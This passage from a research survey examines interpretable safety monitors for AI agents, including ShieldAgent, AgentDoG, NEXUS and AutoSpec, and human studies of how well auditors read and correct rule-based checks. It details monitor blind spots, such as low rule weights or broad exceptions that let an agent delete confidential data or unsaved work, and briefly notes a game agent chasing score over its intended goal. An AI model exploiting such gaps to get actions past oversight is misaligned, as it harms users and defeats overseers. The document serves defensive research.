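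*If the data is confidential and the user has not authorised the action, the agent must not delete the data.*

The language model then rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates, and experts can correct the result. The original policy also covers reading, changing and sharing confidential data, each of which needs a rule. If the model omitted one, the remaining rules would still look sensible.

ShieldAgent learns only how much weight to give each rule, using runs that people or a simulation have labelled safe or unsafe. It compares two possibilities, one where the agent takes the action and one where it does not. The probability of each is proportional to

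e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies),

and the monitor permits the action if taking it is not too much less probable than not taking it.

Suppose the rule above has a weight of 2 and no other rule applies. An unauthorised deletion breaks the rule, so its share is e⁰ = 1, while leaving the data alone has a share of e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 12% and 88%, a gap of 76 percentage points. If the weight were 0.1, the probabilities would be 47.5% and 52.5%, a gap of 5 points. A monitor that allowed gaps of up to 10 points would then let the agent delete confidential data without permission, even though the rule forbids it, so anyone who inspects these rules has to read the weights as well.

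Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on runs from six websites and business applications, half of them unsafe. It was correct about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. GPT-4o, given the whole policy in a single prompt, was correct about 75% of the time. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not show how much the learned weights contributed. They are also weak evidence about coverage. The researchers produced each unsafe run by making an agent break one of the extracted policies, so the test could not include dangers that the documents do not mention.

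When ShieldAgent checked an agent's actions as it worked, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51%. This was the best result of the four monitors tested, but about half of the successful tasks still violated some policy.

### A classifier that names causes

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, takes the opposite approach by training an opaque classifier on traces, but the classifier also labels the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the kind of harm. Its developers generated more than 100,000 synthetic runs, each from a planned combination of these three labels, and about half passed their quality checks. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a later version and tests both versions on a larger set of runs.

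| Share correct | Original, 500 runs | Original, 1,000 runs | Version 1.5, 1,000 runs | Version 1.5, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 92.8% | 64.0% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Source of risk | 82.0% | 46.8% | 75.2% | 24.1% |
| Way of failing | 32.4% | 16.5% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Kind of harm | 58.4% | 40.6% | 62.9% | 28.4% |

The original classifier did much worse on the larger set, although the same laboratory built both sets with similar methods. Labeling how the agent failed was hard throughout, and an engineer fixing the agent would probably want that label most.

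An engineer who disagrees with a named cause, such as "improper tool use", has no readable rule to edit. In the first three columns, one model decides whether the run is safe and a separate model names the cause, so the cause cannot be the reason for the verdict. In the last column, a single model does both. It gave the most accurate verdicts on the larger set but was by far the worst at naming causes.

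On R-Judge, though, the opaque models easily beat the nine rules. F1 was 0.927 for *AgentDoG*, and *AgentDoG 1.5* reports 0.937 for GPT-5.4 and 0.974 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.861 for NEXUS on a slightly smaller set of records. The models received the whole transcript, while NEXUS worked from plans that a program had reconstructed from the runs using keyword lists, and 80 of the original 571 records contained no tool calls to reconstruct. The gap is probably due as much to the information each monitor received as to how it made its decisions.

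### Where errors hide in hybrids

Most of these systems learn little or nothing that a person could read as a rule. The exception in this comparison is *AutoSpec*, which repairs rules from labelled runs.

| System | Where the rules come from | What it learns from runs | What evaluates the predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by Hong and colleagues | People | Nothing | Program code |
| NEXUS | People | A risk score | Program code and keyword lists |
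| ShieldAgent | A language model reading policy documents | Weights for the rules | Language models and other tools |
| *AgentDoG* | It has no rules | The whole classifier | It has no predicates |
| *AutoSpec* | People | Changes to the rules | Program code |

ShieldAgent uses neural models to decide whether predicates are true and logic to work out what follows. This can extend the rules' coverage, since a language model can judge whether a letter is threatening or a customer has asked for compensation. But a correct rule can still give the wrong result if a predicate is wrong, as with the corrupt backup in the file example. Anthropic's monitor made most of its known mistakes in judging one predicate, whether the user had consented.

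Small errors also add up. If a verdict depends on 20 predicates and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it will get all 20 right only 67% of the time. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had GPT-4o check each rule separately and flag a run if any check failed. The false-alarm rate was between 15% and 18%, compared with about 7% for a single prompt. With 27 checks per run, an error rate of 0.7% per check would be enough to produce that many false alarms.

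ShieldAgent sets each predicate to true or false before it applies the weights, so its final probabilities reflect the importance of the rules but not the models' uncertainty about the facts. The probabilistic shields of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, carry a network's uncertainty about each fact through to the final decision. Logging the evidence behind each of ShieldAgent's predicates and testing the predicates separately would make wrong values easier to find.

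Even a rule that looks purely symbolic can depend on a model. In the airline test, the cancellation check requires the user's identification number to match the ticket owner's exactly, but the agent, a language model, supplies the user's number. If the agent copied it from the ticket record instead of using the customer's own, the check would pass for anybody. Taking the number from the customer's login would fix this. Code can also misjudge a predicate when no model is involved. For example, NEXUS flagged a harmless clean-up of temporary files because their location resembled a sensitive one.

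### Evidence from everyday use

Of the monitors described so far, only Anthropic's has error rates measured on people's everyday work. People wrote its rules, so those error rates are not evidence about learned rules. Hossain and colleagues expect NEXUS to be useful in programming tools, office assistants and database software, where an engineer could change one rule without retraining the score. They have not yet tested it on live agents, and they regard its results on their own synthetic plans as upper bounds.

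## Experiments on whether people understand logic rules

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, set three standards for a learning program. The weak standard requires the program's predictions to improve as it gets more data. The strong standard also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols, such as logic rules. The ultra-strong standard, which Cropper and Dumančić recall, also requires people who study the rules to do better at the task than people who study only the data. An opaque classifier can meet the weak standard, and a working ILP system meets the strong one. Testing the ultra-strong standard requires an experiment with people, and for almost thirty years nobody appears to have run one.

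*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) bases its experiments on the reading tests that schools give to children. It defines a rule's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as how accurately, on average, those people can apply the rule to new cases after studying it briefly. The definition requires people to answer without looking at the rule, but in the first of the two experiments the rules reappeared when the questions began. This is closer to the situation of an auditor who can consult the rules while working.

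### Applying a rule to one case

In the first experiment, 78 students who had taken a course in the logic language Prolog saw a family tree and rules defining four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The rules called each relation "p", and the students answered seven questions about it, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. Some students saw rules built from "father" and "mother", while others saw the same rules with "q1" and "q2" in place of those words and two-letter codes in place of people's names. For two of the four relations, the rules also used an invented predicate, which is one that a learning program defines to shorten its other rules. This predicate meant "parent" but was labelled "p1".

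The invented predicate p1 shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but it did not consistently help students. Its clearest benefit was about 1.6 points out of 7 on great-grandparent, among students who saw only codes and did not have to name the relation first, and this was not statistically significant. Meaningful names helped more. Students scored higher on all four relations when the rules used "father" and "mother" instead of codes, although the difference was significant only for grandfather. This is modest evidence that meaningless labels make rules harder to apply, but naming takes little effort, so it seems sensible to have a person name any predicate that an ILP system invents.

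Students who worked out what a relation meant did much better on the questions. For "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75, and the 39 who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The definition of "ancestor" is short, but it refers to itself (a parent of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor), so length was a poor guide to difficulty. "Ancestor" also came last, when some students may have been tired. Having to name a relation before answering did not generally raise scores, so naming it correctly may reflect understanding rather than cause it.

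The second experiment tested the ultra-strong standard directly. It disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry, and 43 other students had to decide which pairs of substances had an "exothermic" relation. A group of 22 first saw ten labelled pairs and a list of known reactions, and tried to work out the definition. Thirteen of them wrote down a definition, and only one of the thirteen was right. The ILP system Metagol found the definition from the same data. In English, a pair is exothermic if a chain of two reactions leads from the first substance to the second.

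Excluding the student who had found the answer, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. The other 21 students saw the rules straight away and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test cannot explain most of the gain. But guessing between the definite answers would have scored about 3, so students who had only the examples must often have chosen "don't know". Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

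Still, people could use a rule that almost none of them could have found, which is what Michie asked for. The rule was short and correct, and the students already knew how to read Prolog.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Longer rules can leave people worse off than no rules. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. An ILP system learned how to win from positions one, two or three moves from victory. Its short rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with two threats and the opponent with none. The three-move strategy is to create exactly one threat, so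 that the two-move rule applies once the opponent has blocked it.

Everyone practised on nine positions and found out which moves were right. Half also saw explanations of the learned rules in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had scored neither very high nor very low before the training. After the training, people who saw explanations did better on two-move positions than people who didn't. The explanations lowered scores on three-move positions and made no difference on one-move positions. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren found the explanations overwhelming.

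Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation does harm if it contains more rules than people can take in, and it cannot help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem unaided. To measure the first limit, they treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules. If each rule fits one of m templates, uses p available predicates and has at most j conditions, the size of the search for n rules is

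mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule makes the search 32 times as large. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which give 34 billion.

Ai and colleagues used participants' descriptions of their own moves to set the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for a small group of students. Because these limits came from the same experiment they are supposed to explain, the window is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a separate test. The limits may be less severe for auditors, who can reread a rule instead of remembering it.

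Teaching the parts of a long procedure in the right order may help people learn it. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no background in programming to sort a list by merging shorter sorted lists. People who learned merging before sorting became better at sorting than people who learned sorting first.

Language models could translate the rules into friendly English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* with a strategy that an ILP system had learned for finding faults in electrical circuits, which is to choose the test that divides the remaining suspects most evenly. Language models wrote explanations of the learned programs, and other language models judged them. In two domains from earlier experiments, the judges preferred explanations produced this way to the hand-written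 templates that had already helped people learn.

Explanations did not help people overall in the new trial. Of the 144 participants, 40 practised without explanations, 62 also read explanations by language models and 42 also read short ones by experts. The three groups did about equally well at choosing tests for circuits, water pipes and ordered lists of numbers. An exploratory analysis found that the experts' explanations helped people who had started well, at least with circuits, but the language models' longer explanations did not.

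Some highly rated explanations were also wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers caught this by checking the explanations against the learned strategy. An auditor who read only the translation of a safety rule could approve something that the monitor does not enforce.

### Judging everything a rule permits

Before approving a safety rule, an auditor has to consider every run that the rule would permit. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to do this for a simulated game of capture the flag. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. The blue team's rules were formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which can include measurements and time limits, as in "reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay at least two squares from red".

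Participants first learned the notation and answered practice questions. They then saw a map with a rule and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, some plan that obeys it loses, or no plan can obey it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer.

On average, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. However, half of the rules in the full set of cases were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

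Accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, so the difficulty was not just the notation. Participants preferred the text but were no better at judging it. The length and depth of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy either, at least between 17 and 49 symbols, which is a reason for caution about using a tree's size to measure its clarity.

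People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher, but their scores varied widely. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with the field were very confident, and equally so whether right or wrong. The other participants were only slightly more confident when they were right.

People usually recognized valid rules, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed a losing plan, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. For example, it is easy to picture a winning plan that obeys the rule "reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20". But the rule does not mention the red agents, so another plan can obey it and walk into one. An auditor who made this mistake with a safety monitor would approve a rule that lets harmful actions through.

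Familiar words may make the problem worse. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter in which trained computer scientists reverted to everyday reasoning when a formal specification referred to things in the real world. A name such as "backed up" makes a rule easier to read, but it may also encourage readers to assume the backup works.

Researchers had often claimed that people could understand temporal logic formulas but had rarely tested this. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested its formulas on anyone other than its authors.

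More effort may not solve the problem. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people judge rules better when they have to produce examples, a form of what teachers call active learning. In their game, an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

One group read each rule and answered. The other two groups had to draw paths before answering. To approve a rule, they needed three winning paths that obeyed it, and to reject it, they needed one losing path that obeyed it. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

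| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read and answered | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. But with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment would more likely than not have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

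The paths people drew show where their reasoning went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Some people correctly rejected a bad rule, but because of a losing path that the rule forbade. People who wrongly approved a bad rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning paths that it permitted, but missed the losing path that it also permitted.

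Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve bad rules may depend on the task. One participant found a good way to resist this tendency by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software generate them.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

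Some mistakes come from the logic itself. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL without measurements or time limits. The project began after two of the researchers attended a robotics talk that introduced the logic incorrectly without the speaker or the audience noticing.

Students and researchers did three kinds of task. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong. For the first task, this share is the number of errors classified in the paper divided by the number of answers.

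| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one run satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All of these people had studied or used the logic before, and the formulas were short. Three misreadings matter particularly for safety rules:

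- **"Until".** In this logic, "no deletion until there is a backup" also requires that a backup eventually exist. An agent that never deletes anything and never makes a backup therefore breaks the rule. About half of the 2021 students missed this requirement when they translated formulas into English.
- **A missing "always".** The formula "the agent does not delete" covers only the first step of a run, and it takes an "always" in front to cover the rest. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas.
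- **"Eventually".** Suppose an agent may log in exactly once. A natural attempt is "eventually the agent logs in and never logs in again afterwards", but this permits any number of earlier logins, because only the last one has to satisfy it. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of mistake.

The first two could mislead an auditor who reads "until" or a bare formula in its everyday sense. The third is more likely to confuse someone writing or correcting a rule.

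Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers to the first task, separating runs that satisfied the formula from runs that broke it. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every case except for the 2022 students on runs that broke the formula. This exception fits the tendency to approve bad rules, but it comes from only 11 people.

### Which of these tasks an auditor performs

The results look contradictory until one compares the tasks. People did fairly well when they had to apply a short rule to one case, and badly when they had to judge everything that a rule permits. In symbols, if φ is the rule and t is a run, the first task is to decide whether

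t ⊨ φ,

which means that t satisfies φ. The second is to decide whether

for every run t, if t ⊨ φ, then t is safe.

A person can answer "no" after finding one harmful run, but must rule out every harmful run to answer "yes". An agent that can move in four directions or stand still has up to 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, paths of 30 steps. Nobody can check these one by one, so people have to reason about groups of paths or search for the worst one.

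The disk-cleaning rule shows the same difference without any temporal logic. A person can apply it to one file with three quick checks. But the rule does not mention the danger of overwriting, and a person who read it more carefully might still not think of that danger.

Differences in the participants and the rules probably also contributed to the results. Muggleton and colleagues tested students who knew Prolog, while Siu and colleagues tested mostly people with no training in formal methods and used rules that also involved time. A better test would give the same people the same rules and ask them to do both tasks.

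After an accident, or when a user complains about a blocked action, an auditor applies the rules to one recorded case. The experiments suggest that a trained person can usually do this if the rules are short. Before a monitor goes into use, the auditor also has to judge everything the rules permit, and the experiments give little reason to trust an unaided reader to do that. A real auditor would have to check that the predicates are accurate too, which these experiments did not test.

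A program could search for a harmful run that obeys the rules only if somebody had defined harm precisely and supplied a model of the environment. Hurley and colleagues could easily have written such a program, because their game had exact winning conditions. But they used those conditions to stand in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", and human auditors are most needed for intentions like these.

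No published experiment appears to have compared how auditors perform with learned safety rules and with an opaque classifier. Ma and colleagues come closest, but they collected practitioners' ratings and did not measure how well people could predict what each monitor would block.

Researchers could test this directly by planting known flaws in a learned set of rules and in a classifier, then counting how many auditors find in each in the same amount of time. The auditors with the classifier should be free to try it on any actions they like, since running it on a few hundred well-chosen actions may reveal more flaws than only reading rules. A third group could both read the rules and run them, as a sensible auditor would.

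## Evidence on whether people can correct learned rules

Correcting a rule takes three steps: noticing that the rule is wrong, choosing a change that fixes it, and finding out what else the change affects. A person can do well at one step and badly at another, and most experiments have tested only one step.

### A sensible exception that allows too much

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's monitor started with this rule:

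*An action is dangerous if it deletes a file, and the file is not backed up.*

The rule's only mistake on the six labelled runs is flagging the deletion of a cache file. An engineer adds the exception "unless the file is temporary", which Ma and colleagues also use to illustrate *AutoSpec*'s automatic edits. The new rule classifies all six runs correctly, raising F1 from 0.80 to 1.

But word processors often keep unsaved work in a temporary recovery file. If somebody has not saved a letter they are writing, that file may be the only copy. The new rule lets the agent delete this file, which the old rule protected. None of the six runs involves a recovery file, so replaying them would not reveal the problem.

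A solver can find such cases before the engineer accepts the edit. It looks for every combination of predicate values that satisfies

old rule ∧ ¬ new rule,

meaning that the old rule flags the action and the new one does not. Here, that leaves deletions of temporary files with no backup. Suppose the library also has predicates for whether the file is open in another program and whether the agent created it. Of the 32 combinations of the five predicates, the edit newly allows four:

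| Open in another program? | Created by the agent? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | The agent's own scratch file |
| no | no | A browser's old cache file |
| yes | yes | A log that the agent's test program is still writing |
| yes | no | The recovery file for somebody's unsaved letter |

The last row should lead the engineer to narrow the exception to "unless the file is temporary and not open in another program". Running the solver again would then return only the first two rows.

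The list is complete only for the predicates in the library. If the word processor crashes, the recovery file is no longer open and has the same predicate values as an old cache file. The solver lists that combination, but the engineer still has to realise that it includes the recovery file. The list can also be too long to read. With 24 predicates, the most that Ma and colleagues use in one domain, the original exception would newly allow up to 2²¹ (about two million) combinations. Showing a few varied examples would be more useful than summarising them as "deletions of temporary files with no backup", which only repeats the exception.

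*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of a policy about who may see or change data. In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight newly permitted cases in negligible time. Four of them involved external grades, for which faculty are supposed to take final responsibility, so an attentive administrator would see that something was wrong.

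Another edit allows relatives of faculty members to take courses and receive grades. Margrave's output showed that some of the changes involved people who were also faculty. Fisler and colleagues hope this will remind an administrator that two professors can be married to each other, in which case the same person could both assign and receive grades. They did not test whether administrators would make the connection. *Margrave*, a thesis on a later version of the tool, also promises an exhaustive list of a policy change's consequences. The method ensures that the list is complete, but its usefulness to readers is still only a claim.

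### Noticing a mistake

In the two experiments on temporal logic, people were only 45% and 65% accurate when judging whether rules were valid, so reading a rule is an unreliable way to find its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its large mistakes.

Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

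People who saw a simple formula with two quantities were better at predicting what the model would say. But in the first experiment, they corrected the model's price for an overpriced apartment less than people who did not see the formula. The same happened in the second experiment, which divided all the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula made no difference. The harmful effect returned in the fourth experiment, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

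Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the details of the apartment. If so, someone reviewing an agent's action should probably form an opinion of it before seeing the rule. The monitor could also flag actions unlike those it learned from.

The participants were ordinary people adjusting prices, so the effect may not carry over to auditors reading yes-or-no rules. The formula was also very useful to the researchers, who chose the unusual apartments after seeing from it that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices. A readable rule may therefore be more helpful for finding ways to make the rule fail than for reviewing cases one at a time.

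### What practitioners said about *AutoSpec*

Ma and colleagues asked 10 practitioners to compare *AutoSpec*'s rules with the language-model classifier. All 10 had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. In each of four scenarios, two with code and two with household robots, they saw a recorded run, the correct label and each monitor's explanation of its decision, and then rated both monitors from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

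| Question | *AutoSpec* | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is it to modify the monitor to improve it? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How confident would you be in deploying it? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The practitioners preferred *AutoSpec* in 101 of the 120 comparisons and rated it equal to the classifier in the other 19. The gap was widest for ease of modification. The practitioners suggested exact changes to the rules but doubted that rewording a prompt would fix the classifier. One worried that a few changes to the prompt might accidentally unblock other calls.

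This is good evidence that practitioners like the rules, but not that they can correct them. Participants saw the correct label for each decision, so they did not have to notice mistakes themselves. The ratings are opinions, and Ma and colleagues did not score the proposed edits. Some of those edits may have been no better than "unless the file is temporary", which looks exact and narrow but can unblock actions it shouldn't. Scoring them would have been fairly easy, since *AutoSpec* already has a program that replays labelled runs through a changed set of rules.

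### Judging cases instead of formulas

Choosing the right change is easier to test, because researchers can decide in advance which answer is correct. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a tool called PICK. A person describes a rule in words, and a language model writes several candidates, typically about four. PICK then finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time. The person accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure".

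When a person accepts a case, every candidate that also accepts it gets a vote in favour, and every other candidate gets a vote against. When the person rejects a case, the candidates that accept it get a vote against, but the others get no vote in favour, so a candidate cannot win merely because the person rejected everything else. Two votes against a candidate normally eliminate it, and the process usually ends with one candidate or none. In an example with four candidate patterns for file locations, accepting "/a/a", "../a/" and "/a" and rejecting "//" left one.

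PICK could help with the disk-cleaning rule. The two versions of the exception differ only on temporary files that are open in another program, so PICK would show the engineer a case like the recovery file, and the engineer would decide whether the agent may delete it. The engineer would not need to think of recovery files first. Rules made of predicates with "and", "or" and "not" meet PICK's technical requirements, because a program can work out where two of them differ. But people also need to judge each case quickly, which would be hard if a case were a long agent run.

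Prasad and colleagues recruited people online who had programming experience. They compared three groups of 50 for regular expressions (patterns that describe text, such as valid dates) and for access policies. The first group chose directly from the list of candidates. The other two used PICK, one with the list visible and one without. The table shows the percentage of people who reached the correct answer.

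| Problem | Chose from the list | PICK with the list | PICK without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of "a" and "b" | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

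People did better with PICK on every problem. The improvement was significant with both versions for the words, the dates and the accounting documents, and with one version for the times and the grades. It was not significant for the variable names or the firewalls. Experience with the notation was not enough to avoid mistakes, as none of the 13 people in the first group who regularly used regular expressions solved both the word and date problems.

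Seeing the candidate formulas made no significant difference to people who used PICK. The benefit seems to have come from judging well-chosen cases, which counts slightly against the view that people can correct rules because they can read them. PICK needs a language in which a program can compare two rules exactly, and readable rule languages often allow this.

The dates problem had no correct candidate, so the right answer was to eliminate all four. PICK users did this much more often than the first group. But in the study of access policies, they were also two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate even though one was correct, so their success with the dates may partly reflect a general tendency to reject. For a safety monitor, rejecting a correct rule is probably the better error, since keeping the old rule and trying again is usually safer than adopting a new one that is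 subtly wrong.

For linear temporal logic, 50 people judged sequences of coloured lights without seeing any formulas. Across three problems, 56% of their answers were correct, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. Prasad and colleagues conclude that novices with PICK can match trained people. However, the trained people had to write their own formulas, while the novices' candidate formulas always included a correct one. People who reached the correct answer typically needed between 8 and 16 judgments, which is manageable for one rule but would be tedious for dozens.

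### Editing a learned tree

Experts can steer a learner in advance, as with the templates Mazzi and colleagues used for their shield, or edit what it has learned. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for turning trained neural networks into decision trees written as short Python programs. In the submarine game Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the score rewards shooting enemies, so the agent rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up when there is a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

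In the table-tennis game Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, but an agent that relies on the opponent's position does badly if the opponent stops moving after hitting the ball. Replacing one variable prevented this failure without affecting normal play.

These edits show that a small change to a readable program can correct a serious fault, but not that users could find such changes, because Kohler and colleagues made the edits themselves and earlier research had already identified both faults. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated the programs highly for clarity and trust but did not edit them. The rescue rate also does not show what else the Seaquest edit changed. The new line comes before all the others, so the submarine will go up even if an enemy is directly above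 it.

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), fifty people played several rounds of a cooking game with an AI teammate, and some could edit the teammate's decision tree between rounds. The trees used simple yes-or-no questions and high-level actions such as "get an onion". People who could edit the tree did better than people who could only read it. But people with an opaque teammate did better than both, and every group scored below a simple programmed strategy for working together.

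The opaque teammates' advantage may come more from training than from editing, since Paleja and colleagues found neural networks easier to train than trees. The result does show that ordinary users can improve a learned tree when they can try each change and see the score. A safety reviewer rarely has this feedback. If a bad edit causes one accident in a thousand runs, the next few runs will probably be accident-free.

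Programs can also edit trees without people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses automatically generated criticism to revise individual branches. In one kitchen, the method found a branch that made the agent pick up a dish too early, and refining the tree raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method records every accepted edit and its effect on the score, which would help a reviewer trace when a fault appeared.

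### Correcting an opaque classifier

People can correct a classifier by giving it new examples or, if it is a language model, by changing its prompt. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with writing rules. In the experiment, 37 non-programmers built filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person first labelled 100 comments, which the researchers used to score that person's filters, and then had up to 15 minutes with each method.

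Prompting was generally the fastest method and produced the best filters. Prompts, rules and examples had similar precision, but prompts had the highest recall. But participants found rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic, examples when they knew what they disliked but could not define it, and prompts when their preferences were clear but general.

All three methods worked poorly for refinement, the part that matters most here. With prompts, precision and recall often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some participants then pasted misclassified comments into the prompt or rewrote it to look like a list of rules. Anthropic had similar trouble when it reworded its monitor's prompt. These results support the practitioners who doubted that they could fix a classifier with a prompt, but the experiment gives no reason to think that rules are easier to refine. Wang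 and colleagues studied rules that people wrote from scratch to match their own tastes, so the results may not apply to learned rules about an agent's actions.

Rules have a clearer advantage for finding out what else an edit changes. Nobody can list every action that a new classifier prompt will unblock. An engineer can replay recorded actions through the old and new versions of the classifier and compare the results, but this is likely to miss rare differences. If a change unblocks a dangerous action that occurs once in 10,000 actions, a replay of 10,000 independent actions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If a rule's predicates are program code, a solver can compare the old and new rules and include that case however rare it is, provided that the predicates can describe it. If a language model evaluates the predicates, the solver can still compare the two rules, but it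 cannot determine which real actions the model will put in each category.
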